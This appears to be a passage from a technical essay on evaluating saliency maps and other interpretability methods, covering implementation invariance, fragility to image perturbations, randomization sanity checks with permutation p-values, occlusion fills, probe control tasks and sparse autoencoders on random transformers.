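$$f=\max\bigl(0,\;\max(0,x_1)-1-\max(0,x_2)\bigr),\qquad g=\max\bigl(0,\;\max(0,x_1-1)-\max(0,x_2)\bigr).$$

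If $x_1$ is at least 1, both compute $x_1-1-\max(0,x_2)$ before the outer ReLU; otherwise, both return 0. At $(3,1)$ both output 1, and the maps are as follows.

| Method | Map for $f$ | Map for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(1,-1)$ | $(1,-1)$ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline $(0,0)$ | $(1.5,-0.5)$ | $(1.5,-0.5)$ |
| Basic LRP rule | $(1.5,-0.5)$ | $(2,-1)$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |

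The LRP maps differ because the rule divides the output in proportion to what the output unit receives from the two features, which is 3 and −1 in $f$ and 2 and −1 in $g$. DeepLIFT has the same problem.

Guided backpropagation returns the same map for both networks. Its score of 0 for $x_2$ is misleading, though, since raising $x_2$ lowers the output. But it breaks the axiom on other networks. The function $-x$ can be written as $\max(0,-x)-\max(0,x)$ or as $\max(0,2-x)-\max(0,x-2)-2$. At $x=1$, guided backpropagation gives a score of 0 for the first version and −1 for the second.

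The gradient depends only on the function a network computes, so two networks with identical predictions for every input have the same gradient even if their weights differ, except at kinks, where the gradient isn't defined. Kindermans and colleagues mistakenly write that the gradient, too, would differ between such networks.

### Should explanations of mechanism obey the rule?

The networks $f$ and $g$ compute the same function in different ways. In $g$, a hidden unit becomes active when $x_1$ exceeds 1, and $f$ has no such unit. A correct description of how $g$ works is therefore false of $f$. Implementation invariance would require the same explanation for both, so explanations of internal mechanism shouldn't obey it.

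This is consistent with Sundararajan and colleagues' argument for the axiom. They define attribution as assigning credit for the output to the input features, and this definition doesn't involve the implementation. They also acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address the logic a network uses.

LRP's scores match the hidden units' contributions to the output for $g$, where both are 2 and −1, but not for $f$. There, the hidden units contribute 3 and −1, whereas the scores are 1.5 and −0.5 because the rule spreads the effect of the constant over both features. Defending LRP's maps as descriptions of the mechanism would therefore require specifying which internal quantity the scores measure and checking them against it. Most people will read a saliency map as showing how the pixels affected the output, and the axiom is reasonable under that reading.

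Some changes to a network should still leave explanations of its mechanism the same. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change how the network works, and a unit with weights $(10,10)$ responds to the same pattern as one with weights $(1,1)$.

Separately trained networks raise a similar question, though they usually compute different functions. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers who study a phenomenon across random seeds implicitly treat the details of each seed as noise. Eitel and Ritter did this when they preferred methods whose maps agreed across ten copies of an Alzheimer's classifier. Their preference makes sense if the maps are meant to show what the scans reveal about the disease. But if a hospital wants to know why its own copy made a particular diagnosis, the map may need to reflect differences between copies.

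### Small changes to the image

A map seems unreliable if it changes completely when the image changes imperceptibly, especially if the prediction stays the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for such changes to 512 ImageNet photographs that the classifier SqueezeNet labelled correctly. They tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

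Random noise that moved every pixel value up or down by 8 changed which pixels scored highest. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The maps' overall shape changed little, however, so this measure overstates the visible effect. Changes designed to alter the map had a larger effect. One moved the bright region from a truck to the cloud above it without changing the predicted class. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

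Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. They adjusted an image $x'$, starting from the original $x$, to minimize

$$\lVert E(x')-E_{\text{target}}\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert S(x')-S(x)\rVert^2.$$

The first term moves the map towards the target, and the second keeps the class scores close to their original values, with $\gamma$ setting the balance. For example, the target for a picture of a dog could be a cat's map. The experiment used VGG-16 and 100 images with each of six methods, including guided backpropagation and LRP. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001.

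The usual reply is that the gradient itself may have changed. For example, a network that computes $x_2+\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ returns the larger of two features. The table shows what happens when the smaller feature becomes the larger one by a hundredth.

| | Input $(1.01,\,1)$ | Input $(1,\,1.01)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Gradient | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline $(0,0)$ | $(1.01,0)$ | $(0,1.01)$ |
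| SHAP, reference values of 0 | $(0.51,0.50)$ | $(0.50,0.51)$ |

The gradient is right both times, because a tiny increase raises the output only if it is in the larger feature. Ghorbani and colleagues say the same about their own results, that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each input and that the fragility is in the network.

The reply works for claims about tiny changes to the pixels, but not for claims about what would happen if a feature were missing. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by at most 0.01 at both inputs, so the effect of removing a feature is almost the same at both. SHAP's attributions hardly change, while integrated gradients shifts all the credit from one feature to the other. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which integrated gradients gives one feature all the credit and Shapley values split it equally,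 and they consider the choice between them somewhat subjective.

The reply is also weaker for methods that don't measure the gradient. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added noise to MNIST digits. The class probability barely changed, but every method's maps changed noticeably, LIME's most of all. The paper attributes LIME's sensitivity to its use of superpixels, which is a property of the method, not the network.

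### Measuring instability fairly

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) argues that we should demand stable scores only when the model is stable. This is sensible, but a stable output isn't enough to show that a model is stable in the relevant way. In the example with two features, the output doesn't change, but the gradient reverses.

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes dividing the change in a map by the change in the input, the hidden activations or the output. Dividing by the change in output here would make a correct gradient look extremely unstable. It is better to make the kind of change the claim is about at both inputs and compare the model's responses. For a claim about missing features, the analyst can hide patches, as in a weight randomization test, but compare the responses between the two images. If the responses are similar but the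 maps differ, the attribution method is probably at fault.

Ghorbani and colleagues, like Dombrowski and colleagues, attribute the fragility to the curvature of the network's function. A small change $\delta$ to the input changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a score of the form $q(w\cdot x)$, whose gradient can change by a proportion that grows with the number of pixels. But that gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so the map wouldn't change if they rescaled it to a fixed total, as they do in their experiments. The example therefore explains changes in the gradient's size but not in its pattern, which require a more complicated network.

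Dombrowski and colleagues replace a network's ReLUs with smooth curves and prove a bound on how much the gradient's direction can differ between two inputs with the same class score. When each gradient is divided by its length, the two differ by at most $\beta C$ times the length of the shortest path between the inputs along which the score stays constant. Here $C$ depends on the weights, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the curves bend. They therefore suggest computing the map with a small $\beta$, around 1, and keeping the original network for predictions. This largely restored the original maps of manipulated images, and it needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50.

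In the example, smoothing with $\beta=1$ gives about $(0.50,0.50)$ at both inputs. These values reasonably summarize how the output responds to fairly large changes, but they are wrong for tiny ones. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that smoothing can drastically reduce faithfulness but can also increase it under some assumptions. Smoothing produces a map of a slightly different network, so the analyst should run the randomization tests on the smoothed map as well.

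### Which changes are relevant

So far, the choice of changes that should or shouldn't matter has rested on intuition. The philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation gives a more systematic way to choose. According to Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, an explanation tells us how one thing would change if we manipulated another. The manipulation has to be an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes as a "surgical" change. To test a claim that $X$ affects $Y$, an intervention has to meet four conditions:

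- It changes $X$, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
- The claim under test predicts that this change in $X$ will change $Y$.
- It affects $Y$ only through $X$.
- It isn't correlated with other causes of $Y$.

In Woodward's example, a barometer's reading falls before a storm because low atmospheric pressure causes both the fall and the storm. If we fix the dial at a random reading, storms still come, which shows that the reading doesn't cause them.

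A bright region over a bird and a correct prediction can occur together because the picture produces both, even if the region doesn't depend on anything the network learned. Randomizing the weights can test whether it does.

The conditions also help explain what goes wrong in many of the tests. In a randomization test, $X$ is what the network has learned and $Y$ is the map. Randomizing a layer that skip connections bypass may violate the second condition, because a faithful map needn't change much. Random weights that shrink every signal violate the third, because the map can fade for reasons unrelated to learning. An occlusion test has a similar problem when $X$ is the snow in a photograph and $Y$ is the class score. As Sundararajan and colleagues note, the score may fall only because the network wasn't trained on pictures with holes in them. Woodward compares such side effects to the placebo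 effect, in which taking a drug can help patients recover even if the drug itself does nothing.

He uses the word "invariance" differently from the literature on saliency maps. He calls a relationship invariant if it describes how one thing changes with another and continues to hold when we intervene. A map that never changes therefore has no invariant relationship with the weights.

Invariance is a matter of degree, and a relationship can be useful even if it holds only within a limited range. It is reasonable to judge results on manipulated images by the same standard. If a method's maps track the model on ordinary photographs with ordinary noise, a researcher can use them to debug a classifier. A bank that lets customers upload their own documents can't rely on the same maps, because someone might alter a document on purpose.

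In the table below, a map that should stay the same may still vary slightly because of rounding, random sampling or the choice of training seed. If a claim is about a contribution relative to a baseline, the test has to re-encode the baseline along with the input.

| Claim | Changes that should move the map | Changes that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes to these pixels would change the class score | New weights or a new input that alter the gradient | Rescaled ReLU units; any network with the same function; a shifted input with corrected biases |
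| These pixels contributed to the output, compared with a stated baseline | New weights that alter the contributions; a baseline that shows a different picture | Any network with the same function; a shifted input and baseline with corrected biases |
| These pixels favoured one class over another | Choosing a class that depends on a different object; random late layers that change the model's response | Adding the same constant to both class scores |
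| The model learned to use this feature from the labels | Shuffled labels; training on the same images to recognize a different object | Retraining on the same labels, if the new network learns the same feature |
| A hidden unit detects this pattern | New incoming weights that make the unit respond to something else | Rescaling the unit; listing the units in a different order |
| The architecture favours this pattern | An architecture that favours something else | New random weights, on average over many draws |
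| The object is here | Moving the object | Replacing the classifier with another that locates the object equally well |

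## Deciding what a pass or a failure shows

If any change in the map counts as passing the weight randomization test, almost every method passes. Hedström and colleagues saw some change in the maps of all ten methods they tested, including guided backpropagation, and concluded that all ten pass in this sense. A procedure that returns new random noise on each run also passes. The test then rules out only deterministic methods that ignore the weights, such as an edge detector.

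In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check on whether randomization affects a map, but reject using the amount of change to choose between two methods that pass. Noise in the maps lowers the similarity score, and a partly randomized network may still compute much of what it did before. Suppose a faithful map of such a network would have a correlation of 0.3 with the original map. A method that scored 0.1 would then rank above one that scored 0.3, although its map changed more than the change in the model warranted.

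A pass also applies to a method rather than to any particular map. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. They place both randomization tests among those that alter the model. They argue that such tests can compare methods, but that only tests that leave the model unchanged can measure the quality of an explanation in actual use. A radiologist therefore can't take a pass as evidence that a particular map is right. A failure is stronger evidence about individual maps. If a method's maps didn't depend on the model's weights for 200 radiographs, the next map very probably won't either.

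### Building a threshold

Dembinsky and colleagues found that few of the metrics come with a clear threshold for a good explanation. A universal threshold would make little sense for randomization tests, because the similarity of unrelated maps depends on the similarity score, the signs and the images. For instance, Sarpong and Commey illustrate good reporting with a model that passes because the cosine similarity is below 0.1. If that threshold were applied generally, it would fail any method with smooth, positive maps, which can have a cosine similarity of 0.96 even when they are unrelated.

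The threshold should instead come from the same method, images and score as the test itself. This takes three comparisons, all for the same image:

- **Trained–random:** the similarity between a trained network's map and a random network's map, which is the usual test.
- **Trained–trained:** the similarity between the maps of two networks trained on the same labels from different random starts.
- **Random–random:** the similarity between the maps of two random networks, which comes from the image and the architecture alone.

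If the trained–random similarity is as high as the trained–trained similarity, erasing everything the network learned changed the map no more than retraining the network did. XRAI did even worse on the pneumothorax radiographs, where its trained–random similarity was higher than its trained–trained similarity.

When the similarity score is a Pearson correlation, the three numbers combine neatly. Shift and scale each map so that its scores have a mean of zero and their squares add up to 1. The correlation between two maps is then the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products, and the squared distance between the average trained map and the average random map is

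$$D=s_{TT}+s_{RR}-2s_{TR},$$

where $s_{TT}$, $s_{RR}$ and $s_{TR}$ are the average trained–trained, random–random and trained–random correlations. The table shows four hypothetical methods.

| Method | $s_{TT}$ | $s_{RR}$ | $s_{TR}$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise that depends on the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image outline plus a learned pattern | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
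| Outline that fades as the network learns | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

The edge detector passes every invariance test and the noise passes every weight randomization test, but both get a $D$ of zero. In the third row, the image accounts for 40% of the variance in every map, and training adds a pattern, the same in every trained network, that accounts for another 30%. An analyst couldn't tell from the trained–random correlation of 0.4 alone whether it was high or low, but comparing it with the random–random correlation shows that the image explains all of it.

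A $D$ of zero is strong evidence against a method when all three similarities are high, but it is inconclusive when all three are low. If one network recognizes a bird by its beak and another by its tail, faithful maps of the two may have little in common, and averaging the maps can hide what each network learned. When the similarities are low, the analyst can check whether each network gives similar maps for slightly noisy copies of the same image. If it does, the maps aren't just noise.

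The formula also works for Spearman correlations, which are Pearson correlations of the ranks, and for cosine similarity if we don't subtract the mean. It doesn't work for SSIM, though the three SSIM values are still worth comparing. With only a few networks, the estimate of $D$ can be slightly below zero by chance.

### From a threshold to a p-value

Random networks cost almost nothing to make, so an analyst can produce many of them and ask how unusual the trained network is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a formal test. The analyst chooses a number $T$ that measures what the claim is about, and computes it for the trained network and for $n$ random ones. If $k$ of the random networks have a $T$ at least as large as the trained network's, the p-value is

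$$p=\frac{1+k}{n+1}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, the trained network is drawn from the same distribution as the random ones. Each of the $n+1$ networks is then equally likely to have the largest $T$, so the trained network has it with probability $1/(n+1)$. Without the added 1s, a trained network with a larger $T$ than every random one would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

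For example, suppose each image contains a digit and a square, and only the digit decides the label. Let $T$ be the average share of attribution on the digit. If $T$ is 80% for the trained network and between 38% and 63% for 19 random networks, then no random network matches the trained one, so $k=0$ and $p=1/20=0.05$. If one random network had a share of 82%, the p-value would be 0.10. The smallest possible p-value with 19 random networks is 0.05, and getting a p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 random networks.

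Using more images doesn't lower this limit, because a test with a thousand photographs and one random network still includes only one draw of the weights. The analyst should therefore average over the images first and then compare the networks.

Training a second network lowers the smallest possible p-value much more than adding another random one. With two trained networks and 19 random ones, there are 210 ways to choose which two of the 21 to label as trained. The analyst can compute $D$ for every choice and count how many give a value at least as large as the real labelling does. If only the real labelling does, the p-value is 1/210, or about 0.005. Reaching that p-value with a single trained network would take 209 random ones.

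The multiple-comparisons problem illustrated by the dead salmon study applies here too. An analyst who tests ten methods at the 0.05 level has a good chance of passing at least one by luck. The simplest correction is to require a p-value below 0.005 for each method. Testing each method at 17 randomization steps raises the total to 170 tests, and the same correction then requires a p-value below 0.0003. It is better to choose one or two steps in advance.

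When the null hypothesis is true, a test at the 0.05 level still passes up to one in twenty results, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* overstates when it says that no dead salmon artifacts can remain if the null hypothesis includes full re-initialization. A small p-value also doesn't show that the effect is large. If random networks put 49% to 51% of their attribution on the digit and the trained network puts 52% there, comparing it with 99 random networks gives a p-value of 0.01, even though nobody could see the difference in a picture.

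The choice of $T$ matters most. For attribution methods, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests the correlation between a network's attributions and the effects of changing its inputs, but this would penalize the best methods. In a linear model, gradient times input gives exactly the effect of setting each feature to zero, so the correlation is 1 for the trained network and for every random one. Then $k=n$ and the p-value is 1, although the method is perfectly faithful to all the networks. A faithful method should also be faithful to a random network, so the null hypothesis is only useful with a $T$ that learning ought to change, such as the share of attribution on the digit.

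### Explanations as statistical estimates

The p-value is one part of a broader proposal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that an explanation is an estimate, inferred from a limited record of what a network did, and that researchers should report it like any other estimate, with its uncertainty and the alternatives it rules out. It separates four ways in which such an estimate can go wrong:

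- It may vary with the random seed or the sample of images.
- No explanation of the chosen kind may fit the network well.
- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.
- The measured quantity may differ from the one in the claim.

Random networks mostly help with the last of these, while repeated runs and corrections for multiple comparisons help with the first.

To make the other problems precise, the proposal describes an interpretability task by three choices: a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network, a set $\mathcal E$ of admissible explanations, and a measure $D_q$ of how wrong an explanation's answer to question $q$ is. The best explanation $e$ minimizes the average error,

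$$L(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D_q(e)\bigr].$$

We might judge a saliency map by how well it predicts the fall in the class score when we hide various sets of patches. Each candidate map gives every patch one score, and its prediction is the sum of the hidden patches' scores. If even the best candidate predicts badly, the patches interact and no map of this kind can describe the network well. If several candidates predict equally well, this test can't determine which one is right.

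A small example shows how the second problem arises. A network has an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two units, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. We explain the network by keeping some of the units and setting the others to 0. Keeping only $A$, only $B$, or both gives the right output for both inputs. Preferring the smallest explanation still leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. But if we set $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, while an explanation that contains only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the explanation that contains only $A$, so only the explanation with both units matches the network in both tests.

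A saliency map can miss features that a classifier uses. If the classifier can recognize a bird from either its head or its tail, hiding one of them leaves the class score unchanged, so a map made by hiding one patch at a time will mark neither as important. Comparing the map with maps from 99 random networks won't reveal this problem. A small p-value is evidence that the map depends on what the network learned, but it provides little evidence about which learned features mattered. Hiding the head and tail together would show that the classifier uses them.

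The proposal's experiments use probes, small models that predict some property from a language model's internal activations. On film reviews, probes for positive or negative sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly re-initialized copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

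A third experiment used the language model Pythia-160m to predict the locations of places from their names. The random networks kept the trained word embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. After random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained model's final layers exceeded that by about 25 standard deviations. A p-value from 100 random networks can't go below 0.0099, so the distance in standard deviations helps show the size of the effect.

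Keeping the trained embeddings is much like keeping the trained lower layers in a top-down test. Both setups test what the randomized part adds to the part that stays trained, so neither can show whether the network as a whole learned anything.

The recommendations exempt exploratory work, where a saliency map only has to suggest an idea that someone then tests in another way. For example, a researcher who sees that a map highlights snow, and then tests the idea by removing the snow from the photograph, doesn't need a p-value for the map. The recommendations also exempt studies of what people understand from an explanation.

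### Passing one test and failing another

Binder and colleagues found that methods that do well on randomization tests are worse at finding the pixels whose removal lowers the class score, which suggests that the tests don't predict how useful a map is. They used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, and averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet images. For each map, they took the 30 square regions (8 or 15 pixels wide) with the highest average attribution, replaced them one after another with the same regions from a blurred copy of the photograph, and recorded how far the prediction fell.

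Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three under top-down randomization. Binder and colleagues saw this conflict as a reason to doubt that randomization can rank methods.

Both results can be right, because the tests measure different things. Many ImageNet photographs show one object, and hiding its most detailed parts will probably lower the score of the correct class in any competent network. A map can highlight those parts without depending on the layers that distinguish between classes. Such a map would help locate important pixels but couldn't explain why the network predicted "husky" rather than "wolf".

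The choice of fill also affects the result. Blurring removes edges and texture but hardly changes a patch of clear sky, so a map that puts its highest scores on edges has an advantage in this test, whether or not it depends on the network. Running an edge detector through the same procedure would show how large the advantage is. If the edge detector performed about as well as guided backpropagation, the occlusion result would be weak evidence in favour of either.

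Binder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding pixels produces partly implausible images and that the results depend on how the pixels are hidden. They still prefer hiding pixels to top-down randomization in one respect, because it measures a property of the trained model that people will use rather than what happens to an implausible model.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that the ranking of attribution methods by deletion score varied widely with the fill, meaning whatever replaces the deleted pixels. The deletion score measures how quickly the class score falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. The researchers tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet images. They filled the gaps with noise, a single value such as zero or the mean, nearby or shuffled pixels, or an image that kept only part of the original's frequencies.

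The best order of features also depends on how we change them in a linear model. Suppose the weights are $(1,3)$ and the input is $(5,1)$, so the output is 8. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 5, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3, so gradient times input, $(5,3)$, gives the best order. If we instead subtract 0.5 from each feature separately, the output falls by 0.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the gradient, $(1,3)$, gives the best order.

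Picard and colleagues prove a general version. For a linear model, the best methods are gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE when pixels are replaced with zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad when random noise between 0 and 1 is added to them. The second result seems to have the wrong sign as printed, because adding a positive amount to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. Subtracting the noise would fix this, and the size of the effect depends only on the weights in either case.

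Choosing a better fill is difficult because it has to remove information without producing images unlike any the network has seen. In tests by Picard and colleagues, fills that removed more information also made the images less like those the network had seen. Even when they covered the whole image, most of the fills still led the network to predict some class confidently. Picard and colleagues propose generating a separate fill for each network, an image that brings the activations of the network's second-to-last layer to zero, and report that this improves the trade-off.

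They also examined the insertion score, which starts from a fully covered image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable across 11 fills, but 80% of its value came from images far from the training data. Stability is therefore not enough reason to trust an evaluation. A ranking may stay the same because, with every fill, the score rises when the restored pixels quickly make the image less strange.

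An analyst using occlusion alongside randomization should try several ways of filling the hidden pixels and include an edge detector and a random map as controls. The table gives a reasonable interpretation of the combined results, assuming that the method beats both controls whenever hiding its top-ranked pixels has a large effect.

| | Hiding the top pixels has a large effect | Hiding the top pixels has little effect |
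|---|---|---|
| Map depends on the weights | Good evidence that the map finds pixels this network uses | The map reflects the network, but not in a way that finds important pixels, or the fill hides them badly |
| Map hardly depends on the weights | The map finds pixels that matter to many networks, but can't show what is special about this one | No reason to use the map as an explanation |

### Finding faults in a model

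People often use saliency maps to find out whether a model has learned something it shouldn't have. When a map highlights the snow behind a husky, the model may rely on snow or the attribution method may be wrong. If the method passes a randomization test, one kind of error is less likely, but the test doesn't show which explanation is correct.

In a 2020 debugging study, Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps did little to expose mislabelled images or bad classifiers of dog breeds. The maps could reveal that a classifier of birds and dogs relied on the background, but this was an easy case because the researchers had planted the fault and knew where to look.

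In a 2022 follow-up, Adebayo and colleagues considered users who don't know what the fault might be. They again planted misleading signals in the training data and confirmed that the models relied on them. They tested attribution methods, explanations based on human concepts, and methods that list the most influential training examples. All three were ineffective when the user didn't already know about the signal, especially if it wasn't clearly visible, as with a blurred background. A saliency map can highlight a region, but it can't show that the region's sharpness is what matters.

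Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a planted signal when it didn't. The same happened with Clark and colleagues' watermarks, which received attribution whether or not the network had learned to use them. Comparing a trained network with a random one can't rule this problem out, because the map may reflect what the network learned about the animal and still highlight the watermark because of its contrast.

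A more direct test is to plant the kind of fault the user fears. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol that Bastings and colleagues developed for text classifiers. The researcher adds a word that gives away the label, checks that the trained model uses it, and then checks whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. For images, the researcher should also train a second network on data in which the planted signal is equally common in every class. A method that highlights the signal in both networks would raise false alarms.

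An attribution method that finds planted words may still miss other faults. A hospital worried about metal markers in the corner of its radiographs can learn a lot by planting markers, but it will learn less about whether the model relies on the brightness of one scanner's images.

### What theory rules out

Some failures don't depend on the network or the images. Sarpong and Commey summarize a 2024 result by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can combine linearity, completeness and a form of faithfulness for every model. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its output for the baseline input. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy linearity and completeness.

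One feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and consider

$$f(t)=t,\qquad g(t)=3t-2t^2.$$

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But at the input, the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is $3-4=-1$, so a small increase in the feature raises the output of $f$ and lowers the output of $g$. Someone who has only the score can't tell which will happen.

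Integrated gradients and SHAP still return the same map for $f$ and $g$ when the models have more features, if we add the same function of those other features to both. Randomizing the weights will usually change the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, so both methods can pass the weight randomization test and still not let us answer this question.

The gradient gives the answer to this question immediately, but it isn't complete and can miss an important feature where the function has flattened out. The theorem is therefore a reason to choose a method to suit the particular question. If the question is specific enough, evaluating the model directly may be simpler. For example, one can check whether raising a feature increases the output by raising it and running the model again.

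Sarpong and Commey also conclude from the theorem that disagreement between attribution methods is unavoidable. The example doesn't support that, because integrated gradients and SHAP agree perfectly on both functions, even though neither method's attributions contain the answer. Agreement between two methods is therefore weak evidence that either can support a claim, especially when both satisfy the same axioms.

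### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods. They ask for the exact model output, the treatment of signs and scaling, the baseline, the random seeds, the result of at least one of the two randomization tests, and measures of faithfulness and stability. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly recommend using several complementary metrics with different reasonable settings, and comparing against random or naive explanations where no threshold exists.

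The checklist is less specific about the randomization test itself, and doesn't require authors to state which layers they randomized or how much the model's output changed. One of its two worked examples reports only that integrated gradients passed under top-down randomization, without a score or the number of draws. Whether integrated gradients passes depends heavily on whether the comparison keeps the signs, so a reader couldn't tell if the signed or the absolute values had passed. The other example reports similarity under random weights for an ensemble of decision trees. Trees have no layers of weights to re-initialize, so the authors would have to explain what they randomized.

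A fuller report can still be short. The table fills one in for an imaginary test of integrated gradients on chest radiographs.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | These pixels raised the pneumonia score, compared with a blurred scan |
| Images | 200 scans, selected at random before anyone saw the maps |
| Networks | Two trained from different starts; 19 with weights from the initialization distribution |
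| Layers | All layers; then the output layer only |
| Change in the model | Responses to 49 hidden patches had a correlation of 0.05 with the original after full randomization, and 0.12 after randomizing the output layer |
| Signs and scaling | Absolute values, as in the hospital's software; each map divided by its root mean square |
| Similarity after full randomization | Rank correlation: trained–trained 0.58, random–random 0.33, trained–random 0.30 |
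| Result | $D=0.31$; the largest of 210 labellings, so $p=0.005$ |
| Controls | An edge detector; noisy copies of each scan; the same test without the input multiplier |
| Other evidence | Occlusion with three fills; a planted marker |

The claim in the example is about pixels that raised the score, but the comparison uses absolute values, which don't distinguish those pixels from ones that lowered it. The hospital would have to display the signed values and repeat the comparison with them, or limit the claim to pixels that affected the score in either direction.

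Researchers should also choose the main score, the layers and the threshold before they see the results. Six similarity scores, two treatments of signs and 17 randomization steps give 204 possible comparisons, and almost any method will look sensitive in some and insensitive in others. Reporting all of them is useful, provided readers can see which one the researchers chose in advance.

If the method fails, the report should specify the layers and the claim involved, because "Guided backpropagation failed" is hard to use on its own. A radiologist who reads "On these scans, the map hardly changed when we randomized the output layer, although the model's responses did" knows not to use the map to explain one diagnosis over another. The result leaves open whether the map can help to locate an abnormality.

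## Applying the control to probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A saliency map shows which pixels may have affected a classifier's output, but not what the classifier computed from them. To find that out, researchers study the network's activations using probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits. A random network is a useful control for these methods too. But many of them are themselves trained on the activations, so a good result may come from what the network learned or from what the method learned in its own training. Separating the two requires a second kind of control, which randomizes the method or its target instead of the network.

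### Probes and control tasks

If a probe can predict a property from a network's activations, as some probes have for parts of speech in BERT, the activations contain enough information to work out the property. But a large probe may just memorize the answer for each word in its training data.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word a random label, so that "dog" might always be class 7 and "run" always class 2, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe can only get them right by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. If two probes both reach 97% on parts of speech, but one gets 70% on the random labels and the other 92%, their selectivities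 are 27 and 5 points. The first probe's success is therefore better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

The control can change which layer looks best. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

Random labels test the probe rather than the network's training. A network's word embeddings (the vectors it starts from) may already group nouns together, so showing that the later layers learned something requires a comparison with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes such a comparison for BERT.

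Researchers have since tried other ways of limiting what a probe can add. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) mentions measuring a probe's accuracy against its complexity, measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, and finding properties without labels, but describes the debate as unresolved. Many researchers now also change the activations and check whether the network's output changes as expected, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

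### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to break the activations into more meaningful parts. It is a small network whose encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list $z$ of numbers called latents, most of them zero, and whose decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$x\approx Wz+b.$$

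Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W$, which researchers hope corresponds to one concept. Since there may be tens of thousands of latents, researchers usually ask a language model to describe each one from the texts that activate it most. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict where the latent is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on what the language model learned. They used the Pythia models, which are transformers (the usual architecture for language models), in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate autoencoders on the activations of five versions of each model:

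- the trained model;
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained one;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- the original model at initialization, before any training;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a word gets a new random vector as its embedding.

In the control, "dog" has a different vector each time it appears, so the activations contain no consistent information about words. The other random versions still receive the same vector for "dog" every time.

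Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, and used 32 latents at a time. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per autoencoder with a task called fuzzing. The scoring model is given a description of a latent and some text with certain words marked, and judges whether the latent was active on those words. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, the score curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance.

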